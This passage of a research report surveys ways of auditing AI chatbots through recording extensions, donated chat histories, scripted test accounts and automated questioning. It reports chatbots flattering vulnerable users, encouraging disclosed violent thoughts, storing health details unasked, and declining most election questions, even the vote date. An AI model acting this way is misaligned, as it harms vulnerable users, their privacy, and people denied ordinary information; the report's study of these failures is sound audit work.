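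The browser loads a content script from the extension on each permitted site. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that this script runs separately from the page's own code but has direct access to the DOM, so it can copy a message once the page displays it.

ShareLM, an extension for contributing chatbot conversations to a public dataset, looks for the page elements that hold the user's messages and the replies, and rereads them periodically (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024, *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*). It then determines whether the messages belong to a new conversation or continue an old one. It stores each new conversation in a database on the user's device, with an identifier, a time and the page's address.

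GESIS Surf, a tool from a German social science institute, saves a copy of the whole page instead. More than 1,000 members of a survey panel have used it over more than two years. Ramirez, Mangold and Stier (2026) point out in *GESIS Surf* that the copy preserves what the participant saw, including personalised content that researchers would miss if they visited the same address later.

An extension can remove personal details before any data leaves the device. GESIS Surf does this with rules for individual sites. On an email site, for instance, it can record the site's name but not the full URL, the page title or the page itself. If a site has no rule, it records everything. It does not remove particular sentences from a page, so researchers who want to study ChatGPT conversations must accept everything in them or add another filter. ShareLM removes names, addresses and phone numbers only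 after the conversation reaches the server, and its developers warn users not to assume that any shared text is fully anonymous.

ShareLM waits 24 hours before uploading recorded conversations. During that time, the user can open a list of them and delete any they choose. GESIS Surf keeps each record on the device only until the user leaves the page or closes the tab, then sends it over an encrypted connection.

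Both tools have a pause control. ShareLM shows a strip at the top of the chat page, with a button that stops the recording. Its developers made the strip visible so that users would know they were being recorded. GESIS Surf has a private mode that ends by itself after 15 minutes. The time limit reduces the data lost when participants forget to resume recording, but recording also restarts for those still discussing a private matter. GESIS Surf shows nothing on the page during normal browsing, so participants are more likely to behave naturally but also to forget that it is there.

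### Reading the page or the stream

An extension can also copy the server's data before the page turns it into a readable answer. The security company Koi describes this technique in its analysis of Urban VPN, a free privacy extension that secretly collected chats. When a user opened a chatbot, the extension inserted a script into the page and replaced the two standard functions for exchanging data with a server. The replacements worked like the originals but also copied everything that passed through them. Urban VPN captured prompts, replies, times, conversation identifiers and the name of the model on ten AI platforms.

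A research extension could do the same with the user's consent, capturing data that the page may not display, such as ChatGPT's search log or a label for the model.

The page is better evidence of what the user read than data from the server, which may include fields that the page never displays or text that it later replaces. A researcher who wants to show that a chatbot gave a volunteer dangerous dosing advice needs the text on the volunteer's screen, and would also want the search data to show that the advice came from a particular website. Recording both also lets the researcher check one against the other.

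The page layout and the format of the data stream can both change without notice. Layouts change often, and vendors do not document the data format for outsiders. Reading the stream is also riskier for the volunteer, because the functions the extension replaces handle every request the page makes, including those unrelated to the conversation. A careful extension would keep only the few fields it needs and discard the rest on the device.

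Some questions can be studied without recording what people and chatbots write. *GPTFootprint* counts successful requests to ChatGPT's server without reading their contents, which is enough to estimate how often someone uses the chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied whether people check a chatbot's answers, using an extension that recorded only the address of the tab in use. Participants could see the list of addresses and remove any of them.

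### Extensions that record chatbots

The National Internet Observatory, a project at Northeastern University in Boston, has applied the social media method to chatbots. Its extension records which sites volunteers visit and saves copies of selected pages, which now include pages from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Approved researchers and journalists can analyse the data remotely in a secure environment but cannot export it.

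ShareLM supports ChatGPT and two common interfaces for openly available models. It followed ShareGPT, an extension that required a click to share each ChatGPT conversation. Users shared more than 400,000 conversations before ShareGPT stopped working, and about 90,000 of those became a public dataset. The ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations, but most of them come from existing datasets that the developers added, not from the extension.

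Two newer university tools are in the Chrome Web Store. The store page for the *Chatbot Data Donation Tool* gives a Stanford contact address but no detail about the extension except that it collects chat history for research. Carnegie Mellon University's *PrompTutor* collects conversations from ten platforms for research on learning, and users can switch the collection on and off. It also has an optional mode that suggests better prompts. Researchers would have to analyse conversations from that mode separately, because the suggestions influence what students type.

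*SearchLog* captures the AI-generated answers in Google and Bing, including conversations in Google's AI Mode, but does not yet record chatbot websites. *ChatGPT Search Insights* is for individual users. It lists the queries, results and citations behind a ChatGPT conversation, and the user can export them as a file. The data stays in the user's browser, so a researcher would have to ask users to send their exported files.

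| Extension | Known users | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| National Internet Observatory | 6,000, according to its store page for the March 2025 version | A research archive; the store page mentions no chatbot findings |
| ShareLM | No total given; "still not large" in 2024 | A public dataset and a usability test with ten people |
| Chatbot Data Donation Tool | Not shown | Available to install; the store page names no study |
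| PrompTutor | Not shown | Available to install; the store page names no study |
| *SearchLog* | Testers only | A technical test on sample search tasks |
| *ChatGPT Search Insights* | Not shown; awaiting store approval | A viewer for individual users |
| *GPTFootprint* | Nine students in the study | A published study of its effect on users |

These tools have so far revealed less about chatbots than the earlier ones did about Facebook and Instagram. *GPTFootprint* tested whether seeing estimates of energy and water use would make students use ChatGPT less. Four of the nine students used it less and four used it more, but this is not evidence about ChatGPT's answers. The clearest finding about a chatbot's own behaviour came from the extension that Guerra and colleagues built to save ChatGPT's search log. The National Internet Observatory has 6,000 users, by far the most of any tool in the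 table, but they installed a general browsing recorder, and some may never open a chatbot.

### When the chat is about somebody else

Research extensions can record sensitive information about people who never agreed to it. Suppose that Anna has installed one and agreed to the recording. She asks ChatGPT whether lithium is safe for her friend Marta, who teaches at the same school, takes the drug for bipolar disorder and has just found out that she is pregnant. Most of the sensitive information in this chat is about Marta, who doesn't know that it is being recorded.

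The usual safeguards do little to protect Marta. Limiting the extension to ChatGPT's website does not help, because Anna asked her question there. Software that removes names may delete "Marta" but leave the illness, the pregnancy and the school. Anyone who knows Anna could then work out who Marta is, and Anna may be easy to identify from her other conversations.

ShareLM's 24-hour delay gives Anna a chance to delete the conversation, but she has to remember to look and then decide on Marta's behalf. Five of the ten people in ShareLM's usability test reported using the list to rate or delete conversations. Pausing the recording works only if Anna thinks of it before she types. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that once the dataset is public, someone has very likely saved a copy, so a later deletion request comes too late.

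Deleting that one conversation may not be enough either. If ChatGPT's memory has stored a note about Marta's lithium, it could come up next month when Anna asks about something else. A tool that copies whole pages may also save the sidebar, where ChatGPT lists the titles of earlier conversations, including any Anna held while recording was paused.

Facebook's complaint about collecting data from people who had not consented was weak against Ad Observer, which collected public advertisements. It was stronger in the Instagram case, where other people's pictures did reach AlgorithmWatch's server, if only briefly. The complaint would be correct about an extension that stores Anna's conversation. A chatbot vendor could make it in good faith or use it as an excuse to stop an audit.

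Researchers could ask Marta for permission, but they would first have to learn who she is, and they could not do this for thousands of conversations. They could instead discard every conversation that mentions another person's health, but that would remove some of the most important cases for an audit, where a wrong answer may harm someone who never used the chatbot.

For many audits, it would be better to analyse the conversation on Anna's device and upload only the result. The software might report that a user asked about a drug in pregnancy and that the chatbot advised her to see a doctor before changing anything. The researchers could count such answers without receiving Marta's story. But they could not check the software's classifications against the text, and automated judges of chatbot replies make many mistakes. They could test the software first on invented conversations, or on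 real ones that mention nobody but the user.

Some research needs the full text, for example to find kinds of harm that nobody thought to count. For that research, a closed environment like the National Internet Observatory's is safer than a public dataset because it limits who can read about Marta, though she still has not consented.

### Missing phones and broken pages

Extensions miss conversations in phone apps, and each one works only in certain browsers. GESIS Surf runs in Chrome and Firefox on computers, and *SearchLog* runs only in Chrome and related browsers. If people ask about work at their desks and about their health on their phones, an extension study will undercount health questions, and a larger sample will not correct the error. An exported history can supply many of the missing conversations because it comes from the account, whichever device the person used.

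Extensions also stop working when a site changes its page. The version history of the National Internet Observatory shows that its developers added support for ChatGPT and Gemini and later had to repair both. *The Decision to Verify* notes that the layout of Google's AI answers changed frequently during the study. Such changes can affect researchers even when they aren't aimed at them. The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* describes how a change to code that supports visually impaired users also interfered with Citizen Browser for a time.

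The worst recording failures are the ones researchers don't notice. If an extension can no longer find the chatbot's replies, its data may look as if the volunteer has stopped using the chatbot. A drop in recorded conversations across all volunteers on the same day may mean the extension has broken. *SearchLog* can run a simulated search before each study to check that recording works, and a chatbot extension could do the same by sending a known question every morning. If the extension saves the whole page, researchers can fix their software and extract the messages again, but they have to store more personal information than they need.

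### Store rules and stolen chats

Most people install extensions from a store run by the browser's maker, so a research team needs that company's approval. Chrome's store is run by Google, which also makes the chatbot Gemini. Under Chrome's current extension system, Manifest V3, all of an extension's code must be in the package that Google reviews. When a chatbot's page changes, a team can no longer send new code from its own server and has to publish an update instead.

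Developers must also declare what data they handle, but the declarations are only a rough guide. The declaration for Stanford's tool lists only "website content". The one for PrompTutor, which also collects chats, also lists personal communications, personally identifiable information and authentication information. The difference may reflect how carefully each developer filled in the form.

The Urban VPN case shows how little a user can learn about an extension from the store. According to Koi, the extension had six million users on Chrome and a badge from Google for following good practice. On 9 July 2025, an automatic update added code that collected chats. The code ran even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reported the case in December, five months after the update. Koi found the same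 code in seven other listings from the publisher, for a total of more than eight million users, over a thousand times as many as the National Internet Observatory had.

Urban VPN disclosed the collection, but few users would have understood the disclosure. The setup screen referred to "ChatAI communication" and presented the processing as protection. The privacy policy said the company disclosed prompts for marketing analytics and shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new setup screen. Koi, which sells software for detecting risky extensions, notes that Chrome's rules forbid transferring user data to data brokers.

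The problem is wider than one publisher. Seetharam and colleagues examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related names or descriptions that appeared in the Chrome store between January and September 2025, and found 154 malicious ones (nearly 3%) that nobody had reported before. Some imitated well-known chatbots, and others were harmless until an update made them malicious. One extension on their list, "Chat AI for Chrome", has the same name as one that the store recommended on the page for Stanford's donation tool, though they may not be the same software.

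Research extensions and malicious ones both need to read the chatbot's page, so a volunteer cannot tell them apart by their permissions. Better signs are an identifiable university, approval from an ethics board, published code and an outside review like the one Mozilla gave Ad Observer. A review covers only the version the reviewers saw, though, and later updates may install automatically. Developers also sometimes sell their extensions. Seetharam and colleagues mention The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose new owner added malicious code. Research teams should therefore ask volunteers to uninstall the extension when the study ends, or program it to switch itself off.

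## Donated chat histories

Donated histories fill several of the gaps that extensions leave, since they include chats held on a phone and can go back to the user's first conversation. Donors also wrote most of their messages before they heard of the study, so it could not have influenced those messages. The main weakness is that an exported file holds only what the vendor puts in it. If ChatGPT's page displayed a warning beside an answer and the export left it out, researchers would not know that the user had seen it.

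### From request to upload

Most chatbot donation studies use ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI has a built-in export tool. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, as of early December 2026, users with Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts can request an export from the settings page, as can some users of ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. Users of ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and ChatGPT for Healthcare cannot, and have to ask the organisation that manages their account. The tool requires a login, so it presumably cannot retrieve chats held without an account. Researchers can therefore study the work people do in personal accounts but would miss, for example, a nurse's questions to her hospital's ChatGPT.

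OpenAI can take up to seven days to send the download link for an export. The link works only for someone signed in to the same account and expires after 24 hours, so a participant who opens the message later than that has to request another export. Consumer users can also request an export through OpenAI's Privacy Portal, even if they can no longer sign in.

The archive contains data files that software can process and a viewer for browsing the chats. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the data files cover the user's profile, conversations, shared links, ratings of replies, and uploaded or generated files. The conversation data includes timestamps and the name of the model used, so researchers can compare models that OpenAI has since retired. The archive omits deleted chats, so researchers can't see conversations that a user deleted out of embarrassment.

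Studies differ in how they obtain consent and remove personal details. For the four-country corpus behind *How People Use ChatGPT*, participants gave consent on the study's website and confirmed that the account was their own. A script removed their names and contact details before upload. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which analysed the same corpus, instead describes software that removed these details after the files arrived. If they were removed only after upload, the researchers held the names for a time, but the files may have gone through both steps.

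*Bowling with ChatGPT* did not collect the profile file. It required the conversations, left the other files optional and asked donors to fill in a survey after the upload. It paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for the optional files.

Researchers can also offer donors something other than money. For *AI-Wrapped* (2026), Fang, Karny and colleagues gave 82 American adults a personal report in the style of Spotify's annual summaries. Participants uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories and could first delete anything they did not want to share. The researchers kept only the analysis. The reports work better as an incentive than as evidence, because although they flagged 73.2% of participants for relying too much on AI, the software had to produce three "red flags" for everyone and was instructed to be "slightly ruthless".

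### The rights behind the request

The legal basis for many donations is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Article 20, on portability, lets them get a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided and pass it on to someone else. They can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company where this is technically feasible. Article 15 is broader because it also covers data a company has inferred about them, such as a memory that ChatGPT created.

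Under both articles, the participant requests the chat history and decides whether to share it. Neither article gives researchers a right to it, and researchers who accept a history take on their own duties under the same law.

Sanderson and Mohammed (2024), in *A Multi-Stakeholder Approach for Leveraging Data Portability to Support Research*, argue that users' legal right to their data makes donation more secure than methods that depend on a company's goodwill. X sharply raised the price of its API after Elon Musk bought the company, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. A company cannot withdraw a legal right in the same way, and the right also applies to services too small for the EU's special rules on researchers' access to platforms.

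The legal protection does not cover every donor. Nearly half of the 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives residents no such right. They could take part because OpenAI's export rules vary by type of account, not by country, but OpenAI could change those rules.

### How conversations changed over three years

*Bowling with ChatGPT* introduced InVivoGPT, a dataset of donated chat histories containing 825,000 prompt-reply pairs. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the results describe fairly heavy users. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the topics, the personal data that users disclosed and how each side steered the conversation.

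Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. ChatGPT suggested what to discuss next in about 43% of exchanges, and users followed the suggestion in 18.3%. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. Some of the increase may come from conversation length, since longer conversations give users more chances to follow a suggestion.

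In the second InVivoGPT paper, Dash and colleagues used 80 of the histories to study ChatGPT's memory. Each memory record in the export links to the message that triggered it, so the researchers could compare what ChatGPT stored with what the user had written. They judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in the user's words.

They also checked whether ChatGPT followed OpenAI's policy, which bars it from storing sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks. About 7% of the 2,050 memories, or roughly 140, contained data from the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. Users had explicitly requested only 84 of the 2,050, so ChatGPT must have stored some of the sensitive data without being asked. This assumes that GPT-4o labelled the memories correctly, but its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

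Dash and colleagues identified requests to save a memory by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently. Zaman and Hoque searched the four-country corpus with a similar list in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and also found that more than 95% of memories were unrequested. Their search would also have missed requests that used none of the listed words, but there would have to be a great many of these to change the result.

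Later exports may be less informative about memory. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's 2026 announcement of "dreaming", a background process that builds memories from many conversations at once. If this process leaves no record in the individual chats, researchers will no longer be able to trace a memory to the message it came from.

### Four countries and one in five health chats

*How People Use ChatGPT* covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited the users through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, between December 2025 and February 2026. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's published categories to compare the results with the company's own. Work accounted for 18.5% of conversations in India, compared with the 27% that OpenAI reports worldwide. The Indian donors were young and many were students, which probably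 explains part of the gap.

The researchers also grouped conversations by similarity, without using OpenAI's categories, and found that translation between Urdu and English was the most common topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Outsiders could not learn this from OpenAI's worldwide figures, and they cannot reanalyse the conversations behind those figures.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* used 15,555 conversations from the same corpus. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its least safe reply. About one in five conversations scored in the high-risk range, for reasons such as unsafe dosage advice or failure to recommend a doctor.

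Gemini then rated the replies again with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated unsafe for the person asking. For instance, advice on heavy lifting may suit a healthy adult but not someone who mentioned recent surgery in a chat a month earlier. Researchers could not have found these risks in isolated chats.

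ChatGPT may have lacked the information it failed to use, since the corpus goes back to 2022, before ChatGPT had a memory, and even later versions may not have had access to everything in the profile. The risk ratings also came from Gemini, not a clinician. One of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country and found a specific failure in all 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk, but this check could not measure how many dangerous replies Gemini had missed.

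In the study, the high-risk share also rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. This is weaker evidence that the models became less safe, because people may have brought more serious problems to the newer models, and a longer conversation has more replies that could lower its score. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask several models the same questions.

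### Panels and linked records

Researchers can also obtain histories from a company that has already recruited the donors. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used chats that 2,626 paid American volunteers had contributed through Measure Protocol, a behavioural data company. The volunteers wrote more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. Measure Protocol supplied the histories without direct identifiers, so the researchers never learned who the donors were.

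The researchers selected about 84,000 conversations on finance and health and looked for signs that users were struggling, such as repeating a request or asking for clarification. Short replies led to less repetition when their vocabulary was more varied, but this pattern weakened as replies got longer. The sample is large, but only about 3,000 of the conversations are with Gemini, too few to draw many conclusions about it.

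Donated chats are more informative when researchers combine them with other records. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with the surveys and tasks they had completed on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. These workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, but 68.4% of them had used it at least once. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, only 11.3% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI for a study. The 408 donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 63% of the survey sample. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 68.4% and 11.3%, so many workers in the survey had probably forgotten or concealed their use.

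### Histories from people who came to harm

Extensions are poorly suited to studying rare harms because people would have to install one before the harm occurred. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses chat histories collected afterwards from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from those people's relatives. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details before passing on the chats. The final sample contains 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 users, one of whom died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

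The researchers used a Gemini model to label the messages and checked 560 labels by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

Moore and colleagues chose these users because they had been harmed, and kept only histories with signs of delusion, so their percentages cannot show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear whether 80% is unusually high. The histories show that chatbots in public use gave these replies to vulnerable people, which simulated conversations such as those in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cannot show.

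*DelusionEval* (2026) turns chat histories from 18 affected users into a test with 677 conversation excerpts. Current chatbots still showed the same kinds of behaviour when tested on these excerpts. The conversations are realistic, but the users were responding to an older chatbot and might have written something else to a newer one.

### How WildChat differs

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations. They took place on a free chatbot that researchers ran on OpenAI's API, not in ChatGPT itself, and users knew that their conversations would be shared. The collection is good evidence of what some people ask a chatbot, but it has the same problems as any API test when used to study how ChatGPT replies.

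*Bowling with ChatGPT* compares InVivoGPT with a version of WildChat that has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. Nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation, and just 837 were active enough to have qualified for InVivoGPT. In a random sample of 300 of those 837, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 among InVivoGPT's donors. WildChat is therefore much less useful for studying how a person's use develops, although anyone can check results based on it.

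### Who donates

People who hand over years of private chats may differ from those who refuse, so donation studies may not be representative. Many people who are willing to donate also drop out. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about 80% of people were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those, or roughly a quarter of the original group, completed the process.

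Willingness to donate also depends on what researchers ask for. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss participants agreed to donate their conversations with a chatbot during the experiment. Many did not regard the questions in those chats as personal. People who have discussed their marriage or health with ChatGPT would probably be more cautious. Participants in *AI-Wrapped* worried about being judged even though the researchers did not keep their chats.

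*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their histories from Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, with participants who did not donate theirs. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and disclosed more about themselves. They also tended to have lower well-being, which matters in a study of how chatbots affect well-being. The researchers adjusted their results using a statistical model of who donates, but such a correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured differences that the data cannot confirm.

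Some evidence suggests that people who donate data do not always differ greatly from those who refuse. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records too, and 425 agreed. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as often as those who agreed. However, the comparison does not include people who refused to share their chats in the first place.

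Researchers can also choose questions that depend less on who takes part. *How People Use ChatGPT* compared donors' first three active months with their last three. The share of conversations in which donors expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points on average. A change in the mix of users cannot explain this, because the comparison follows the same people. The size of the increase is less certain, since the software often misclassified ordinary requests as personal expression. The result may not apply to people who don't do paid online tasks. Conversations from the same donor also tend to be similar, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of conversations suggests.

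### What remains after removing the names

Removing names and contact details does not make a long chat history anonymous. In May 2026, Zaman and Garimella tested this with 1,057 histories from the four-country corpus (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*). They deleted every message in which software found an explicit statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, a freely available language model, to infer each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

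On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender. The paper is unclear on whether the researchers also removed place names before this test, and any that remained would have made the country easier to guess.

Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and placed about half of the Pakistani users in another country, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An advertiser using such a model would learn private facts about some people and be misinformed about others.

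Country, gender and age do not identify a person on their own, but they narrow the search, and the conversations add more detail. Zaman and Hoque reported in September 2026 that 21.3% of conversations in the corpus contained personal health information. They rated 3.6% as a high or extreme privacy risk because of details such as a stigmatised condition or a precise location. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* had classed only about 8% of the corpus as health conversations. The privacy study's figure is higher partly because it also counted details mentioned in passing. Removing all conversations about health would therefore leave much of the health information in the corpus.

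The researchers protect participants' privacy mainly by restricting access to the text. *How People Use ChatGPT* published labels for each conversation instead of the text. Its team considered a public release like WildChat's but decided against it because a history spanning several years can identify someone through a combination of life events, and because participants had agreed to research but not to publication. Academics can apply to read part of the text if they agree not to identify anyone. The InVivoGPT team promises to delete its data within three years of the project's end.

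Analysing donated chats can expose them to another company. The InVivoGPT researchers sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, reasoning that participants had already shared their conversations with an OpenAI model. Zaman and Hoque avoided this exposure by running an open model on their university's computers.

Privacy protection can also limit what researchers know about the donors. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, studied 10,536 messages from 36 American students and collected no information about the students beyond their exports. The researchers therefore could not say which subjects the students were taking, although this probably influenced how the students used ChatGPT.

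### Proposals for easier donation

In 2023, *Beyond Red Teaming*, from New York University's Center for Social Media & Politics, proposed that AI companies build chat donation into their products. It argues that simpler donation would bring in a more representative group of donors, because every extra instruction puts some people off. It also argues that companies would benefit, because without evidence about ordinary use, public debate would focus on tests designed to make chatbots fail.

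The proposal is less convincing on privacy. It claims that chatbots avoid the complications of social media because a chat contains no posts by other people, and OpenAI's terms give users ownership of it. But if Anna asks ChatGPT about Marta's pregnancy and medication, she can't consent on Marta's behalf to donating the chat, even though she owns it. An easier donation process would collect more conversations like this one, so donors would need a simple way to remove them.

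The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes data portability, wants services to send data directly to a recipient chosen by the user. Its *A turning point for AI portability* notes that ChatGPT and Claude let users download their data, but that the direct transfers described in Article 20 remain rare. The organisation has helped develop a common format for conversation histories and is testing a registry that checks whether recipients store data securely and obtain proper consent.

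If vendors adopted these tools and accepted universities as recipients, a participant could send a history without waiting for an email or handling a ZIP file. A common format would also make it easier to combine histories from several chatbots. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, and those conversations were missing from the data. However, easier transfers would not persuade people who fear being judged, and employers could still refuse to release chats from work accounts.

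## Scripted test accounts and automated questioning

Donated chat histories contain only what people asked. If a teenager and a 40-year-old received different advice about dieting, they had probably also worded their questions differently, so their histories cannot show whether the chatbot was responding to their ages. To find out, researchers can open two accounts that differ only in date of birth and send both the same questions. Scripted test accounts like these let researchers choose the prompts, the timing and much of what the product can learn about the user. When the user's identity does not matter, researchers can send a long list of questions from blank accounts instead.

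Test accounts also spare volunteers from making dangerous requests. In their English and French tests, Steel and colleagues still left out child sexual abuse material, one of the seven categories of harm in the Canadian bill.

### Matched accounts on TikTok

Social media researchers have used matched accounts to study how a platform treats children. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) checked whether TikTok obeys a European Union ban on showing minors ads based on profiles of their interests. Each pair of accounts represented a 16- or 17-year-old and a 20- or 21-year-old with the same gender, the same interest and a German internet connection. The small age gap made it less likely that generational differences in taste would explain the results.

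A new account gives TikTok almost no data for personalising its feed, so on the first day each account searched for videos on its topic and watched, liked and saved the relevant ones. It then spent an hour a day in its feed for ten days, at the same time as its partner. GPT-4.1 classified each video, based on its description, as matching the account's interest or not. The software watched matching videos to the end, liked them and saved them, and skipped the rest.

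The researchers started with four pairs of accounts but dropped the politics pair because their software had trouble classifying the videos. TikTok showed the remaining accounts, which simulated an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some kind of advertising. The ads that companies pay TikTok to show went mostly to the adult accounts. The adult fitness account received 301 and the minor's fitness account none, although in the beauty pair the minor's account received 21 and the adult's only 6.

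Most of the advertising that minors saw was unlabelled promotion by creators and brands, which the EU ban does not cover. Of 223 such videos, 204 matched the minor's interest. This does not show that anyone was targeting minors, because in fitness and gaming such promotions matched the adults' interests about as often. TikTok also recommends these promotions like any other video, so an account that likes only beauty videos will see more beauty promotions. The study does show that a minor's feed can contain a lot of personalised advertising even if TikTok follows the rule.

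With only one account for each age and interest, some of the differences may also be due to chance. Another team at the same institute, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), ran four accounts for each combination of topic and opinion. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* used 68 accounts in its full study. Differences among accounts that follow the same script show how much TikTok's feed varies by chance.

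### AI Forensics' election questions

Audits of chatbots can use much simpler accounts if the aim is to ask many questions. In October 2023, AI Forensics investigated how Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, answered questions about elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found factual errors in about 30% of the answers. Researchers usually did such studies by hand and on a small scale, so the group built software to ask more questions. *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) describes the software.

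The software starts with question templates, most of which contain a blank. A template might ask what a party proposes on migration, with a blank for the party's name. A script fills the blank with every term that fits the template's country and subject, then translates the question into the chosen languages. In the first full run, 119 templates and 512 fill-in terms produced 11,164 prompts for five countries in five languages. A typo in one template can spoil hundreds of prompts, so each template has a revision date that lets the team discard answers to a faulty version.

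A scheduler sends the prompts to Copilot, checks that each one receives the planned number of answers, and can repeat the set at intervals. For each prompt, an automated browser enters the text on Copilot's website and saves the answer and its sources in a database. The browser connects through a server in the country the prompt is about, so a question about a Dutch election can appear to come from the Netherlands.

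In the last step, human annotators follow a written guide to label each answer, for example as correct, wrong or evasive, and open the links to check the sources. AI Forensics recommends that a second person review every label. Even at one minute per answer, labelling 11,164 answers once would take 186 hours.

The group used the pipeline mainly to study moderation, which here means a chatbot declining to answer a question about an election. On the same set of prompts, Gemini declined 98% of the time and Copilot about half the time. For questions about the 2024 European Parliament elections, Copilot declined 90% of the time in English, 80% in Polish and 28% in German. Auditors who tested only in English would have concluded that the safeguard nearly always worked. Machine translation of the prompts may explain some of the variation between languages, although the method includes a human review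 of the translations.

A high moderation rate is not necessarily good for voters, since a chatbot that declines every election question also withholds the date of the vote. The audits did influence the vendors. The Dutch broadcaster NOS used the pipeline and found that chatbots would help write campaign material even though their own rules prohibited it. After hearing from the investigators, Google and Microsoft restricted their chatbots' answers about the European elections.

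AI Forensics used the same methods to test ChatGPT Search soon after OpenAI launched it at the end of October 2024. The search tool sometimes summarised and linked to Russian state media that the EU had banned. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the vendors have since changed their models and rules.

### Planting memories in five chatbots

Blank accounts cannot show what a chatbot does with information it has gathered about someone. For *FORGETMENOT*, researchers invented two people, told five chatbots about them and then tested what the chatbots remembered. Because they had written every detail, they knew exactly what each chatbot could have learned, which is much harder to establish from a donated chat history.

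Each invented person had 83 attributes, including a diet, an income, a medical condition and a history of drug use. The team chose unusual but plausible values, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult. If a chatbot later named the illness, it was very unlikely to be guessing. This safeguard is weaker for attributes with few possible values, such as gender.

The accounts disclosed these details in two ways. Some mentioned them in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks. Others pasted in an email or document that contained the details along with words such as "remember", then asked the chatbot to summarise the text or do a similar task. The chatbot may mistake those words for an instruction to store the contents, when the user only wants help with the text.

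The researchers first considered nine products. Perplexity and Meta AI dropped their memory features during the study, Mistral's free version allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok's bot detection blocked their software. This left ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The researchers logged in by hand, and the software then ran about 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026.

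To measure storage, the team deleted the chats but kept the chatbot's saved memory. It then looked at the memory page, asked the chatbot what it remembered about the user, and asked about each attribute separately. An attribute counted as stored if it appeared in any of these checks. The team then deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the results for accounts that had mentioned the details in passing. The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages for all five products.

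| Product | Attributes stored | Attributes on the memory page | Answers revealing the attribute, memory kept | Answers revealing the attribute, memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | None | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | None | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

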